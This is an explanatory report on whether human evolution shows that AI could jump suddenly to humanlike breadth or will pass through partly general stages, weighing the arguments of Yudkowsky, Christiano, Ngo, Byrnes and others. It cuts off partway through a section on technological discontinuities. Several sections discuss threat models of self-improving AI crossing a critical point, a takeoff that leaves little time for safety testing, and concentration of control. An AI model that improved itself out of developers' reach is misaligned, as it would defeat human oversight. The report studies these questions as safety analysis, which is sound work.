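# Human evolution and whether AI must be partly general before it is as general as humans

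## The question and the terms it needs

Humans can learn almost any cognitive task that other humans can do, from navigating by the stars to writing software. No other living species can learn nearly as wide a range of tasks. Most early artificial intelligence (AI) systems did only one job each, but many researchers expect a later system, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), to match the human range. They disagree about what will come before it. There could be a long series of less general systems first, or AGI could come almost directly after much narrower ones.

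People cite human evolution in this dispute because humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor only a few million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Some writers infer that a fairly small change to a mind can greatly expand the range of tasks it can do, and that AI could change in a similar way. On this sudden view, AI as general as humans could arrive with few or no partly general predecessors of the same kind. The gradual view is that AI, as single systems or collections of them, will become more general through many useful intermediate stages. The weak-evidence view is that human evolution provides little evidence about the order in which AI systems will appear.

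### Breadth and strength

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. Its engineers would have had to write another program for it to play draughts. A chimpanzee cannot play chess, but it finds food over a large territory, keeps track of allies and rivals, and learns to use simple tools. An ordinary person would lose to Deep Blue every time, but could learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, and could also learn to cook, read a contract or program a chess computer. Deep Blue is the best of the three at chess but has the narrowest range of abilities, and the person has the widest.

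Breadth is the range of different cognitive tasks that a system can do or quickly learn, as distinct from how well it does any one of them. A person's breadth can include chess even if they have never seen a chessboard, because they could quickly learn to play. Definitions of AGI often make the same distinction between breadth and skill. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) treats versatility and proficiency as separate requirements, and describes the AI systems of its time as less versatile than well-educated people but far better at certain tasks.

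Breadth also comes in degrees. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) discusses an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which classes the Go-playing program AlphaGo as a "virtuoso" narrow system because it performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults in one domain. That scale has five levels of strength above the lowest but only two levels of breadth, narrow and general. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this two-way division and proposed five levels of generality, the highest of which covers the whole suite of human cognitive tasks. This report's question is about the levels in between, which a two-way division leaves out.

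Generalisation here means using what a system learned in training to do well on tasks unlike those it was trained on. A narrow system does well only on the task, or the few similar tasks, it was built or trained for. A partly general system generalises well beyond its training tasks, but over a clearly smaller range than humans do. A system with humanlike breadth can learn roughly the whole range of cognitive tasks that people can learn, about as easily as they do.

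The emphasis on generalisation follows a distinction that Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, drew in 2020. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task they want it to do. Ngo compares this to electricity, a very general technology that engineers must still adapt to each use. His examples are the programs that learned StarCraft, Dota or Go from enormous amounts of play. In the generalisation-based approach, a system draws on earlier experience to handle new tasks with little or no training on them. Ngo's example is GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that was trained only to predict the next word in a body of text but also did well on other language tasks without specific training.

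Ngo treats humans as an example of the generalisation-based approach. Evolution and childhood gave people skills such as abstraction and communication in settings quite unlike a modern workplace, and adults reuse those skills in jobs their ancestors never did, such as running a company. There are too few chief executives to supply the training data a task-based system would need, and simulating everything that affects their decisions seems infeasible. Ngo therefore expected systems that generalise to master such work first, although the task-based approach could achieve a lot where data is plentiful, as in driving.

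Ngo treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, partly because people divide up tasks rather arbitrarily. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself and later played humans with different styles. An observer could count playing itself and playing humans as one task or two. The same arbitrariness affects any attempt to measure breadth by counting tasks. A system trained separately for each of five hundred jobs would have a high count but might still fail at a new one.

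In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo offered three signs of generality: coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a few demonstrations, and acting coherently over days or months. He suggested that memorised rules of thumb are not enough for any of these. He also acknowledged that nobody yet understands general intelligence in mechanistic detail, and much of the disagreement about how suddenly it could appear stems from this lack of understanding.

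### Three claims and three pictures

People who say that AI must become partly general before it becomes fully general may mean one of three things, and the evidence bears on each differently.

The strongest claim is that partly general systems are necessary, meaning that every route to humanlike breadth passes through them. One workable route without them would refute it, even if no developer ever took that route. Human evolution is most relevant to this claim because a real case of a short route would cast doubt on any argument that the route must be long.

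A claim of likelihood is the weaker claim that partly general systems will probably come first, whether or not they have to. Whether it is true depends on the nature of minds, but just as much on what developers find easiest to build, what they can sell, and how big a step they take from one model to the next. A person can consistently think that partly general systems will almost certainly come first but don't have to.

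A further claim, of usefulness, is that the partly general systems will be capable enough, and around for long enough, for people to notice them and learn from them. This claim can be false even if partly general systems do come first. The mathematician I. J. Good raised an early version of this worry in 1959, in a passage quoted in Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Good thought it probable that "no mechanical brain will be really useful" until it was close to a critical size, so there would be only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many excellent ones. Lesser machines would exist before then, but people could learn little from them.

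The usefulness claim can also hold in part, because partly general systems might be easy to notice but leave too little time to act on what they reveal. In the interview with Filan, Ngo expected a noticeable and significant ramp-up before AGI, but could not say whether it would last more than a couple of years. He thought it might well be shorter than the time governments or the field of machine learning need to change course. For comparison, he cited global warming, which took decades to win serious attention, and the coronavirus, which took months or years to change people's thinking.

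Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has distinguished several ways humanlike AI could arrive. In the "brain in a box" scenario, a single system with something like the full set of human abilities appears suddenly after a period of fairly limited systems. In another, AI systems smoothly become more capable and more general, so that the first one with humanlike breadth is only a little broader than the one before. In a third, many specialised systems together come to do most of what people do. Eric Drexler has made the fullest case that such systems could reach superhuman performance on complex tasks.

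The question is hard to answer yes or no in the world of specialised systems. Each system may stay narrow, so a single system with humanlike breadth could still appear without a partly general predecessor. But it would appear in an economy that AI had already transformed, among people with long experience of powerful machines, so its arrival would change much less than the arrival of a brain in a box. The same history can therefore look sudden or gradual, depending on whether one measures breadth in single systems or across the whole collection.

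### The evolutionary starting point

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) compared the genomes of humans and other apes and dated the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. At roughly 25 years per generation, the human line has had about 220,000 to 250,000 generations since then, which leaves room for many intermediate stages between the common ancestor and modern humans.

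Over that time the brain more than tripled in size. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) lists average volumes of 405 millilitres for chimpanzees and about 1,330 for living humans. The oldest fossil skull that may belong to the human line, *Sahelanthropus*, held about 360 to 370 millilitres, though at around seven million years old it slightly predates the genetic estimate of the split. Tattersall and colleagues think the growth was episodic, but Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, find a gradual and accelerating increase within species.

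The review *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* dates the beginnings of farming to about 12,000 years ago, which falls in the last 0.2% of the time since the split. Modern science took shape in Europe in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, within the last 0.01%.

None of these figures measures breadth. A skull shows how large a brain was, and the remains of a farm show what a group of people did, but neither shows what an individual could have learned with a good teacher. The dates also cover only the change from something like an ape's breadth to a human's, not the whole change from narrow systems to general ones, because the ancestor that humans share with chimpanzees was presumably partly general already.

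### Jumps in breadth, jumps in power, and speed

A jump in breadth is a large, abrupt increase in the range of tasks that an individual mind or system can do or learn. It differs from a jump in technological power, which is an abrupt increase in what a population can make and do. Human technological power grew enormously after farming began, but the brain did not grow with it. In the figures of Tattersall and colleagues, *Homo sapiens* skulls from before farming average 1,499 millilitres, more than those of living people. A person born 30,000 years ago might have been able to learn calculus if someone had taught it to them. If so, most of the progress from stone axes to space rockets doesn't show how suddenly human breadth appeared.

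Generality and power can also occur separately in AI. A program that only broke codes could give its owner great power while being as narrow as Deep Blue. A system with humanlike breadth might at first be too slow or expensive to change much.

A discontinuity is a jump in some measure of progress far above what its earlier trend would predict. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the past rate a single advance delivers at once. It reports that advances worth more than about ten years appear to be rare in technology generally. By this standard, a very fast change need not be a discontinuity if the trend was already steep.

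Whether progress looks smooth also depends on what it is plotted against. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, but not necessarily with calendar time. If AI systems took over much of AI research, research effort could shoot up within months, and capabilities with it. That progress might look like a jump over time but could still lie close to the earlier trend when plotted against research effort.

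### Why the order matters for safety

If AI becomes general gradually, partly general systems will give developers some warning. Developers can test safety methods on these systems while they are not yet very dangerous, and fix the methods that fail before building anything stronger. Google DeepMind relies on this. It argues in its plan that, given approximate continuity, safety methods only have to cope with the improvements developers can currently foresee, not with arbitrarily capable systems. The plan allows for some surprises, as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. Generality matters because when a model suddenly improves at one thing, its weakness at other things usually still limits the harm it could do in the real world. A sudden improvement at everything would remove that protection.

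OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once thought of AGI as a single discontinuous moment, but now sees the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. Under the older view, it was sensible to treat each current system with more caution than its apparent power called for, so OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2. Given its current view, the company releases systems step by step to learn from their use.

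Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* likewise says that gradual progress would leave time to test AIs slightly below the human level and to bring governments on board, while a sudden leap would come with little warning. The essay adds that gradual progress has a drawback, because many companies and states would share in the outcome and no one would be well placed to steer it. A sudden leap could instead concentrate control. According to AI Impacts, a decisive advantage for one party arguably requires a large discontinuity, so the case for planning against that outcome depends on how likely such a discontinuity is.

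Continuous AI progress may be less safe than it sounds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, published a staff member's reply to OpenAI, *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. It points out that "continuous" means on trend, though people often misread it as slow and gradual. OpenAI expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and thinks the world afterwards will differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. The reply argues that being able to predict such a large upheaval does not make it safe.

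Practice on earlier systems is also more useful the more closely they resemble later ones. OpenAI acknowledges that lessons from earlier models, or from different training methods, are useful but not definitive for later models. A decade of experience with chess programs would have taught developers little about how to make a language model honest. To be useful for safety, then, a less capable earlier system has to be the same kind of system as its successor and general enough to fail in some of the same ways.

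## The view that humanlike breadth could arrive suddenly

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, defended the view that humanlike breadth could arrive suddenly in a 2008 online debate with the economist Robin Hanson. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with each invention a starting point for others. Yudkowsky expected a much sharper change, mainly because an AI could improve its own design, but he also pointed to human evolution. AI Impacts lists the evolutionary argument, which it calls "hominid variation", among the reasons people give for expecting a discontinuity near AGI.

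### The argument in steps

The argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection shaped the brains of human ancestors on a small range of tasks, such as finding food, making tools and dealing with rivals. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes human brains as "mostly adapted to modeling and outwitting other humans".
2. People use those same brains for mathematics, programming and space flight. As the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes puts it in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), "our one brain design, without modification" was enough to invent farming, science, computers and rocket ships.
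3. The change from apelike ancestors was short and genetically small. In Byrnes's words, "not much evolution happened between us and chimps".
4. A small change to a mind can therefore turn limited generalisation into very wide generalisation. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky compares general intelligence to "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".
5. AI developers could make a similar change, and so go from systems of limited breadth to humanlike breadth in very few steps.

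People on both sides can accept the first two steps. Ngo does, since he treats humans as his main example of generalisation. The claim about suddenness depends on the third and fourth steps. These hold only if the change was small and happened inside the individual mind, because a species could also do more by storing up knowledge over generations. The fifth step assumes that engineers and natural selection meet similar difficulties in a similar order.

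### What Yudkowsky infers from hominin brains

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asks how much more thinking power a mind gains from each further effort to improve it. If each improvement takes far more effort than the last, an AI that works on its own design will soon stall. If the effort needed stays level, the AI could speed up. Hominins are the only known case in which such improvements continued up to the human level, so Yudkowsky looks at how much they improved relative to the amount of natural selection they underwent. He considers brain size separately from the brain's algorithms, which are the methods by which its neurons turn signals into useful thought.

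Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains by Yudkowsky's figures, and a little over three times by the averages that Tattersall and colleagues give. Yudkowsky doubts that size explains much. He argues that selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early hominin, had been enough to make a human, the change would have taken much less time. He concludes that better algorithms account for most of the difference.

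He then uses the growth of the brain as evidence of how much those algorithms were worth. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allows it to do the same thinking on 19%. If more thinking would bring little benefit, selection should favour a smaller brain that saves the energy. Hominin brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more worth having. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, as when cheaper lighting leads people to spend more on light. Yudkowsky infers that extra neurons kept improving thought, and that better thought kept helping hominins to survive and reproduce. He admits that the argument shows only the direction of these effects, not their size.

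The energy argument is good evidence against a barrier just above the ape level, but much weaker evidence for a sudden jump. The gradual view also predicts a brain that grows for millions of years because the benefit of each small increase outweighs the extra energy it uses.

For algorithms, Yudkowsky relies on timing. He estimates that 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, a later hominin with a larger brain, and that 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. The later improvements therefore did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. He expects the objection that the earlier interval might contain ten times as much improvement. He answers, in what he describes as hand-waving, that tools, campfires, throat shapes and brain sizes all seem to advance at a steady or slightly rising pace. He adds that if each advance had been much harder than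 the last, other species would have caught up. Chimpanzees, for example, would have had time to develop a simple protolanguage while hominins were slowly acquiring full grammar.

Yudkowsky thinks selection on intelligence probably also became stronger over time. He uses population genetics to argue that each improvement to the brain must still have been quite valuable, because mutations with tiny benefits would mostly have disappeared. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so in a population of *N*. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time about 875 generations. But stronger selection also weakens the third step of the argument. Yudkowsky accepts that the distance in design from *Homo erectus* to modern humans could be significant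 even compared with the distance from a mouse to *Australopithecus*, in which case the change took relatively few years but was not especially small.

He thinks it was still limited, because a mutation that is useful only alongside another cannot spread until the other is common. A third that depends on both takes even longer to spread. A few hundred thousand generations allow few long chains of this kind. This would explain why human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains with many small adjustments. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have.

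Yudkowsky also considers whether intelligence was a fluke that only looks easy because observers exist only where it happened. He imagines burglars with five hours to open five locks, each of which would normally take ten or a hundred hours. The few who succeed will have opened the locks at fairly even intervals, however hard each lock was. Very improbable steps in evolution should likewise be far apart in the Earth's history, and the period from *Australopithecus* to humans is probably too short to have included one. This last part of human evolution was therefore probably about as easy as it looks.

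To apply this to AI, he imagines that engineers take eighty years to build an AI like *Homo erectus*. He would be astonished if they then needed another ninety to match modern humans, because natural selection took far longer to reach *Homo erectus* than to get from there to modern humans. But he allows that engineers might instead match *Homo erectus* by quite different means, as chess programs match human players, and then get stuck. Even if they don't get stuck, the *Homo erectus* AI comes first, and it would be partly general. The thought experiment is about how long such a system would remain the best available, and it gives no reason to think developers could skip it.

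### Missing gears and chain reactions

A clock with one gear missing does not tell the time. Yudkowsky uses a similar comparison with a last gear to argue that a mind with a nearly complete design may have much less than nearly complete abilities. If general intelligence is like this, developers could make many improvements with little gain in breadth and then see a large gain from one more.

*Hard Takeoff* calls the evidence from evolution "only a light suggestion". Human and chimpanzee brains have similar anatomy, and, according to the essay, sophisticated artefacts seem to appear quite suddenly some tens of thousands of years ago. But several million years is long enough for many complex adaptations, so the human mind could result from a long cascade of changes. The comparison also cannot be literally true of evolution. Natural selection keeps only what works in each generation, so no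 ancestor had an almost finished general mind that did nothing until the last part arrived.

The last change must have improved a mind that already worked. Yudkowsky guesses that it was either reflection, the brain's ability to model or control itself, or a change in motivation, such as greater curiosity, which would have led hominins to use their existing brainpower differently. If it was motivation, he would not expect a matching jump in AI, and would expect AI to be effective at earlier stages than human evolution suggests. The missing-gear comparison therefore supports the sudden view only if AI developers also lack the missing part.

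*Missing gear for intelligence*, a page on a personal wiki, distinguishes a missing gear from a "secret sauce", a large conceptual breakthrough near the end of AI development. A missing gear can be a minor adjustment, which makes it harder to predict because developers make minor adjustments all the time. The page also describes payoff thresholds, where an AI slightly too weak to help with AI research becomes useful after a small improvement, so the value of its work jumps even though the AI changes smoothly.

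Yudkowsky's other comparison is with the first artificial nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago. Each neutron in the pile can split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. Physicists use *k* for the average number of new neutrons each one produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in small steps. At first the neutron level rose after each step and then settled. The last small step raised *k* to 1.0006, and the level then grew exponentially, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

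In the AI version, *k* is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. The reactor shows that a smooth change in a cause can produce an abrupt change in its effects. It proves nothing about minds, and Yudkowsky says that he does not intend an argument by analogy. He suspects that something similar may have happened in hominins, as better algorithms and larger brains each made the other more worthwhile.

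But self-sustaining growth is different from breadth. Yudkowsky himself discusses a specialised programming AI that might improve itself significantly with less general intelligence than a mouse. Such a system would pass the critical point while still narrow, so the reactor comparison is mainly about jumps in speed and power.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, used both chimpanzees and nuclear reactors as examples in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* they write that human brains contain no extra module for being very smart, and that a smooth path leads from brains like a chimpanzee's to brains like ours. An observer who could see only the brains, they argue, would struggle to tell which species would one day walk on the Moon. They say nobody knows whether AI will cross similar thresholds,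 but in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* they answer "Probably". They acknowledge that the length of the tasks AI can complete has grown along a fairly steady exponential curve, but argue that steady growth can still lead past a critical point, as it does in a reactor.

This version no longer requires a sudden change in the mind. The abrupt difference between what chimpanzee and human societies can achieve is a jump in technological power, not necessarily in breadth.

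### Whether generality comes in degrees

Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment*, makes the bolder claim that a system either has general intelligence or does not, with nothing in between. Ruthenis compares this to Turing completeness. A computing system is Turing-complete if, with enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. There are some computations that a system just short of Turing completeness cannot carry out, however fast it runs.

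Ruthenis thinks that people have a similar kind of universality, because they can model any mathematical object and can group many parts into a simpler whole, as when a chess player sees a long sequence of moves as a strategy. With pen and paper to extend their memory, they could in principle understand anything. In replies to critics, Ruthenis names two components of this ability: a way of building models of entirely new situations, and a planning method that can use any such model. A person can work out some tactics for a new game after hearing the rules and before playing it, whereas an animal that tries a new fruit learns what it is and whether it is good at the same time. On this account, a system that looks partly general is really a large collection of special skills.

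Even if generality arrives suddenly, a system may need time to make full use of it, as humans with modern-sized brains lived by hunting and gathering for thousands of years before they built civilisations. A newly general AI might still rely mostly on its older, specialised skills, and so look much like the AI before it. Ruthenis concludes that developers would probably miss the change. This also makes the theory difficult to test, because an AI's visible abilities could broaden gradually whether or not it had suddenly become general.

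One commenter on the essay objected that Turing completeness is a very low bar. Extremely simple systems meet it. Another commenter noted that ordinary computers, including some that ran planning programs, met it decades ago without becoming generally intelligent. Ruthenis replied that Turing completeness is only a prerequisite. A further comment offered the sum 1 + *r* + *r*² + … as a better comparison. The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8 and 10 when it is 0.9, but it grows without limit when *r* reaches 1. If generality works like this, there is a real threshold, but systems below it still differ greatly in what they can do.

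In the exchange *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, a critic argued that the jump could well end at or below the human level. If it ended below, the result would be a partly general system. Ruthenis replied that if humans were not fully general, some processes in the world would seem completely beyond understanding, and none do. This is weak evidence, because people may not notice what they cannot think about.

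Ruthenis counts Yudkowsky as an ally, but Yudkowsky rejected much the same comparison in 2013. He pointed out that a patient, immortal person could simulate a great mathematician's brain with pencil and paper without understanding the mathematics, and that an immortal mouse would count as universal too. He credits humans with "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees, which is a difference of degree. He thinks that if there is a true threshold of generality, humans are still below it.

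Language models could provide a test of the all-or-nothing account. Ruthenis argued in 2023 that they have a vast stock of ready-made skills but cannot develop new ones by themselves. A commenter predicted instead that a good test would find a modest ability to handle new problems, and that this ability would grow fairly continuously rather than jump from nothing to the human level.

### Byrnes and brain-like AI

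Byrnes also argues that humanlike breadth could arrive suddenly, based on how the human brain works. He believes in a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and expects that a new learning method, closer to the brain's, will have it. He points to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Byrnes regards it as a nearly uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and learns its skills from experience. He argues that its design must be fairly simple because the genome is small. Since nobody has worked out how it operates, he concludes that at least one compact and very powerful way of learning remains undiscovered.

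He guesses that once a brain-like method can do anything impressive, researchers will need no more than about 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. He expects the transition to take between zero and two years, and does not rule out it happening within a single training run. He also guesses that one gaming graphics card could be enough to train a system to the human level. These estimates rest largely on his own opinions about what the brain computes.

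Byrnes gives two main reasons for expecting such a short transition. The first is that few people would notice or fund a brain-like system until it was very capable, because language models would already do almost everything it could do, and do it better. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, whereas a brain-like system would have to work its way up to understanding, much as AlphaZero taught itself board games. The second reason is that a slow transition needs a bottleneck, something that lets a system do impressive work but keeps it well short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, and Byrnes cannot think of one. Language models have improved through a long series of better algorithms, but in a July 2026 note he attributes this to their dependence on data and computing power, which he does not expect brain-like AI to share.

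One objection is that if such a profitable method existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare. He lists a few inventions that could have come years earlier, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. These examples show that a simple idea can go unnoticed, but they are weak evidence of how quickly a new kind of AI would improve after its discovery.

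Byrnes's case depends very little on human evolution. His main argument mentions chimpanzees in one sentence, and it would be nearly as strong if humans had taken a hundred million years to evolve from apes, because it rests on the brain existing and its design fitting in a small genome. The brain's simplicity also does not rule out weaker versions of the same design. Chimpanzees have a cortex too, and if it learns in much the same way as the human cortex, it is a partly general version of what Byrnes expects someone to build. He expects developers to pass that stage quickly because they could easily make such a system larger, faster and better tuned.

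### The objection from similar brains

Ngo argues against Yudkowsky that a sharp change in how humans think would require a major change in the brain's basic algorithms. He thinks this is unlikely because human and chimpanzee brains are so alike and had so little time to diverge. He prefers to explain human success without a new algorithm, if possible. On his account, chimpanzees already have a good deal of general intelligence, but they lack a range of small adaptations that would direct it towards skills such as technology. Those adaptations became far more valuable once hominins could pass knowledge on. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so Ngo does not expect them to get a similar boost later.

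The objection is strong against the view that humans acquired a whole new way of thinking. It is weaker against the missing gear hypothesis, because a small part can matter greatly without being a new algorithm. *Missing gear for intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that removing gears that make up 2% of a machine's mass can reduce its performance by much more than 2%. His example is feral children, who have human brains but grew up without human company and teaching. The example shows that a small loss can be crippling, but the children lacked culture, so it fits Ngo's explanation at least as well.

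The same page quotes the writer Wei Dai, who notes that the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann must have been built much like an ordinary professor's. Dai speculates that a few adjustments could produce a comparable gain in AI. The comparison is fair evidence that small differences in brains can have large effects on achievement. But von Neumann and the professor both had humanlike breadth, so it is only evidence about how much ability can vary among minds that already have that breadth.

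A commenter on Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* asks whether a simple change could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. If not, humans must have crossed a fairly sharp threshold to become able to do so, and larger AI models might cross one too. If so, natural selection had left an easy improvement unused, and AI developers who look for such improvements would probably find it early. The similarity between human and chimpanzee brains does not show which is true, since it is consistent with either one powerful change or many small ones.

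### What the argument would establish

If the argument is sound, it refutes the idea that the final stage of development, from limited to humanlike breadth, has to be long or involve major redesign. Partly general systems could still be necessary. The apelike ancestors of humans were presumably partly general, as were the hominins that came between. Evolution offers no example of a narrow mind that became as broad as a human one without passing through such stages.

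The argument makes a sudden arrival believable but does not establish how probable it is, which depends on how developers search for better designs. Yudkowsky expects them to find each stage no harder than natural selection did, because they can plan ahead. Freely rotating wheels, for example, are common in engineering but very rare in living things. Foresight could shorten the route, but it could also help developers find and sell useful systems along the way. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replies that chimpanzee evolution was not primarily selecting for skills such as developing technology.

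The argument most weakens the claim that partly general systems would be useful. Such systems could come first, and people could still learn little from them because they were unimpressive, looked like ordinary narrow systems, or soon became outdated. Human evolution doesn't show how soon that would happen. *Homo erectus* survived for well over a million years, which is short only compared with the hundreds of millions of years of animal evolution before it, and the fossil record provides no way to convert either period into years of AI research.

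## The view that breadth will grow step by step

Christiano's reply to the evolutionary argument is the best-known case for gradual progress. Astral Codex Ten describes him as the successor to Hanson, whose arguments he revisited and extended in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. A takeoff here is the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to overwhelming.

Gradual growth, in this view, can still be fast. Christiano predicted that world economic output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. By comparison, a doubling takes about 23 years at 3% annual growth. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo says that even Christiano's version of the takeoff is much faster than in any mainstream view.

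### Changing selection pressures

Christiano accepts that humans became far more capable than other apes quickly by evolutionary standards. He doubts that AI will do the same, because AI developers select for different things than natural selection did. Ngo calls this the changing selection pressures argument.

Christiano argues that natural selection did little to improve chimpanzees at science, designing technology or building up culture, because these skills would hardly help them find food, get on with their group or raise their young. The skills overlap slightly with the ones chimpanzees do need, and he thinks this overlap is the only reason humans evolved. Because selection did so little to improve these skills, easy improvements may remain. He would not be surprised if some simple changes to a chimpanzee made it much better at science, technology and culture.

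The benefits of a skill can also change quickly. Natural selection does not favour a skill just because distant descendants will need it. It also acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups. Someone who passes on a useful technique helps everyone nearby but gains very little personally. If circumstances change so that a neglected skill begins to benefit those who have it, selection can favour one previously unused improvement after another, and the skill improves fast.

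Christiano thinks the same is true of optimisation in general. Whatever a process selects for tends to improve continuously, while everything else can change abruptly. AI Impacts gives the example of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, whose number could rise suddenly if one rich person took an interest in them. Nobody is trying to increase that number now, so its past trend is a poor guide to its future.

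AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start, so they will notice small gains in usefulness and build on them. Christiano concludes that usefulness should rise fairly smoothly up to humanlike AI and beyond.

This conclusion applies to breadth only if breadth is useful. Christiano argues that if a general ability to reason and learn is as valuable as people suppose, developers will accept higher costs or slower systems to get it. It should then appear early, in a weak form, in systems that are still worse than people at most things. People who imagine early AI as a person with a slowly shrinking handicap will expect generality much later, when the handicap is gone.

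Yudkowsky went through Christiano's post point by point in September 2021 and found this very plausible, but he doubted it would give anyone much time. Developers could give the first general system a hundred times more computing power, and the argument doesn't show that the result would take years to become dangerous. Christiano's argument therefore better supports the claim that partly general systems will probably come first than the claim that they will be around long enough to learn from.

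### How much the human case can prove

Christiano also argues that human evolution can give only limited support to the sudden view, because another good explanation is that natural selection neglected the relevant skills and then suddenly rewarded them. Suppose that intelligence either improves smoothly when something selects for it or comes in jumps. Let *p* be the probability that, if intelligence improves smoothly, natural selection would still change in this way and produce the human record. The record is then at most 1/*p* times as likely if intelligence comes in jumps as it is if intelligence improves smoothly, so it can multiply the odds of jumps by at most 1/*p*.

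If *p* is one half, the odds at most double, so a person who started 10% confident in jumps should end up no more than about 18% confident. If *p* is one tenth, the same person could reach 53%. Yudkowsky objected that theories which explain away an awkward fact often deserve a low probability, which in these terms means he thinks *p* is small.

Part of Christiano's explanation is hard to dispute, since no chimpanzee would leave more descendants by understanding physics. The claim that chimpanzees would gain little from better culture is much less obvious, because a chimpanzee that learned more from its mother about tools or food might well have more surviving young. The size of *p* depends largely on whether selection neglected skills like this, and Ngo's criticism focuses on that question.

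### The usefulness of a chimpanzee stage

A chimpanzee would be nearly useless in an office or a laboratory. If AI followed the same path, a system one step short of humanlike breadth might also be worth almost nothing to a company, and people would have little reason to build, sell or study it. Christiano replies that chimpanzees are useless because nothing ever selected them to be useful. Developers would have been selecting AI for useful work all along, so a system at a comparable stage should already be quite valuable. AI Impacts similarly expects that selection for humanlike success could produce agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that were humanlike but somewhat less capable.

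In a 2018 interview with the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Christiano went further and said it was conceivable that an intelligence only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would badly outcompete people at both. He pointed out that chess seems to take all of a person's intelligence, yet a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can play it better than any human. Science clearly makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but he thought nobody knew how much better.

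The crow example is better evidence that AI will be useful early than that it will be broad early. A crow-level scientist might be brilliant in the laboratory but unable to learn much else, just as chess programs are good only at chess. If AI at the chimpanzee stage were useful only in this narrow way, Christiano would be right about usefulness, but developers would still have no partly general system to learn from.

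Ngo notes that AI can be useful before it is good at every part of a job, because people can fill in for its missing abilities. An animal has no such help, so it has to be fairly good at everything it needs to do to survive. AI Impacts gives the example of drivers, who already use computers to navigate but steer for themselves. Such partnerships have limits, because a human driver cannot use the fast reactions of a computer that cannot drive safely.

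Yudkowsky instead says that chimpanzees are useless because they are not general. Building a nuclear power plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no ancestral environment required, so natural selection could never have trained an animal for each of these separately. Because humans can build one anyway, he again infers that a fairly compact change to a brain can make an animal capable in many fields at once.

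Christiano can accept that inference, because his argument supposes that simple changes could make a chimpanzee much better at science. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI developers would find such a change early, while their systems are still weak, or late, when it would have a much larger effect. Yudkowsky agrees that generality should develop at least somewhat differently when developers are selecting for it.

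### The rarity of large jumps in technology

AI Impacts looks at other technologies to judge how likely a late, sudden improvement is. It had verified only about five cases in which a single advance equaled more than ten years of earlier progress, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and knew of several other likely ones. There have also been smaller jumps, such as one in computer chess in 2007 that equaled a little over five years of progress. AI Impacts then asks whether there is any special reason to expect a large jump near AGI.

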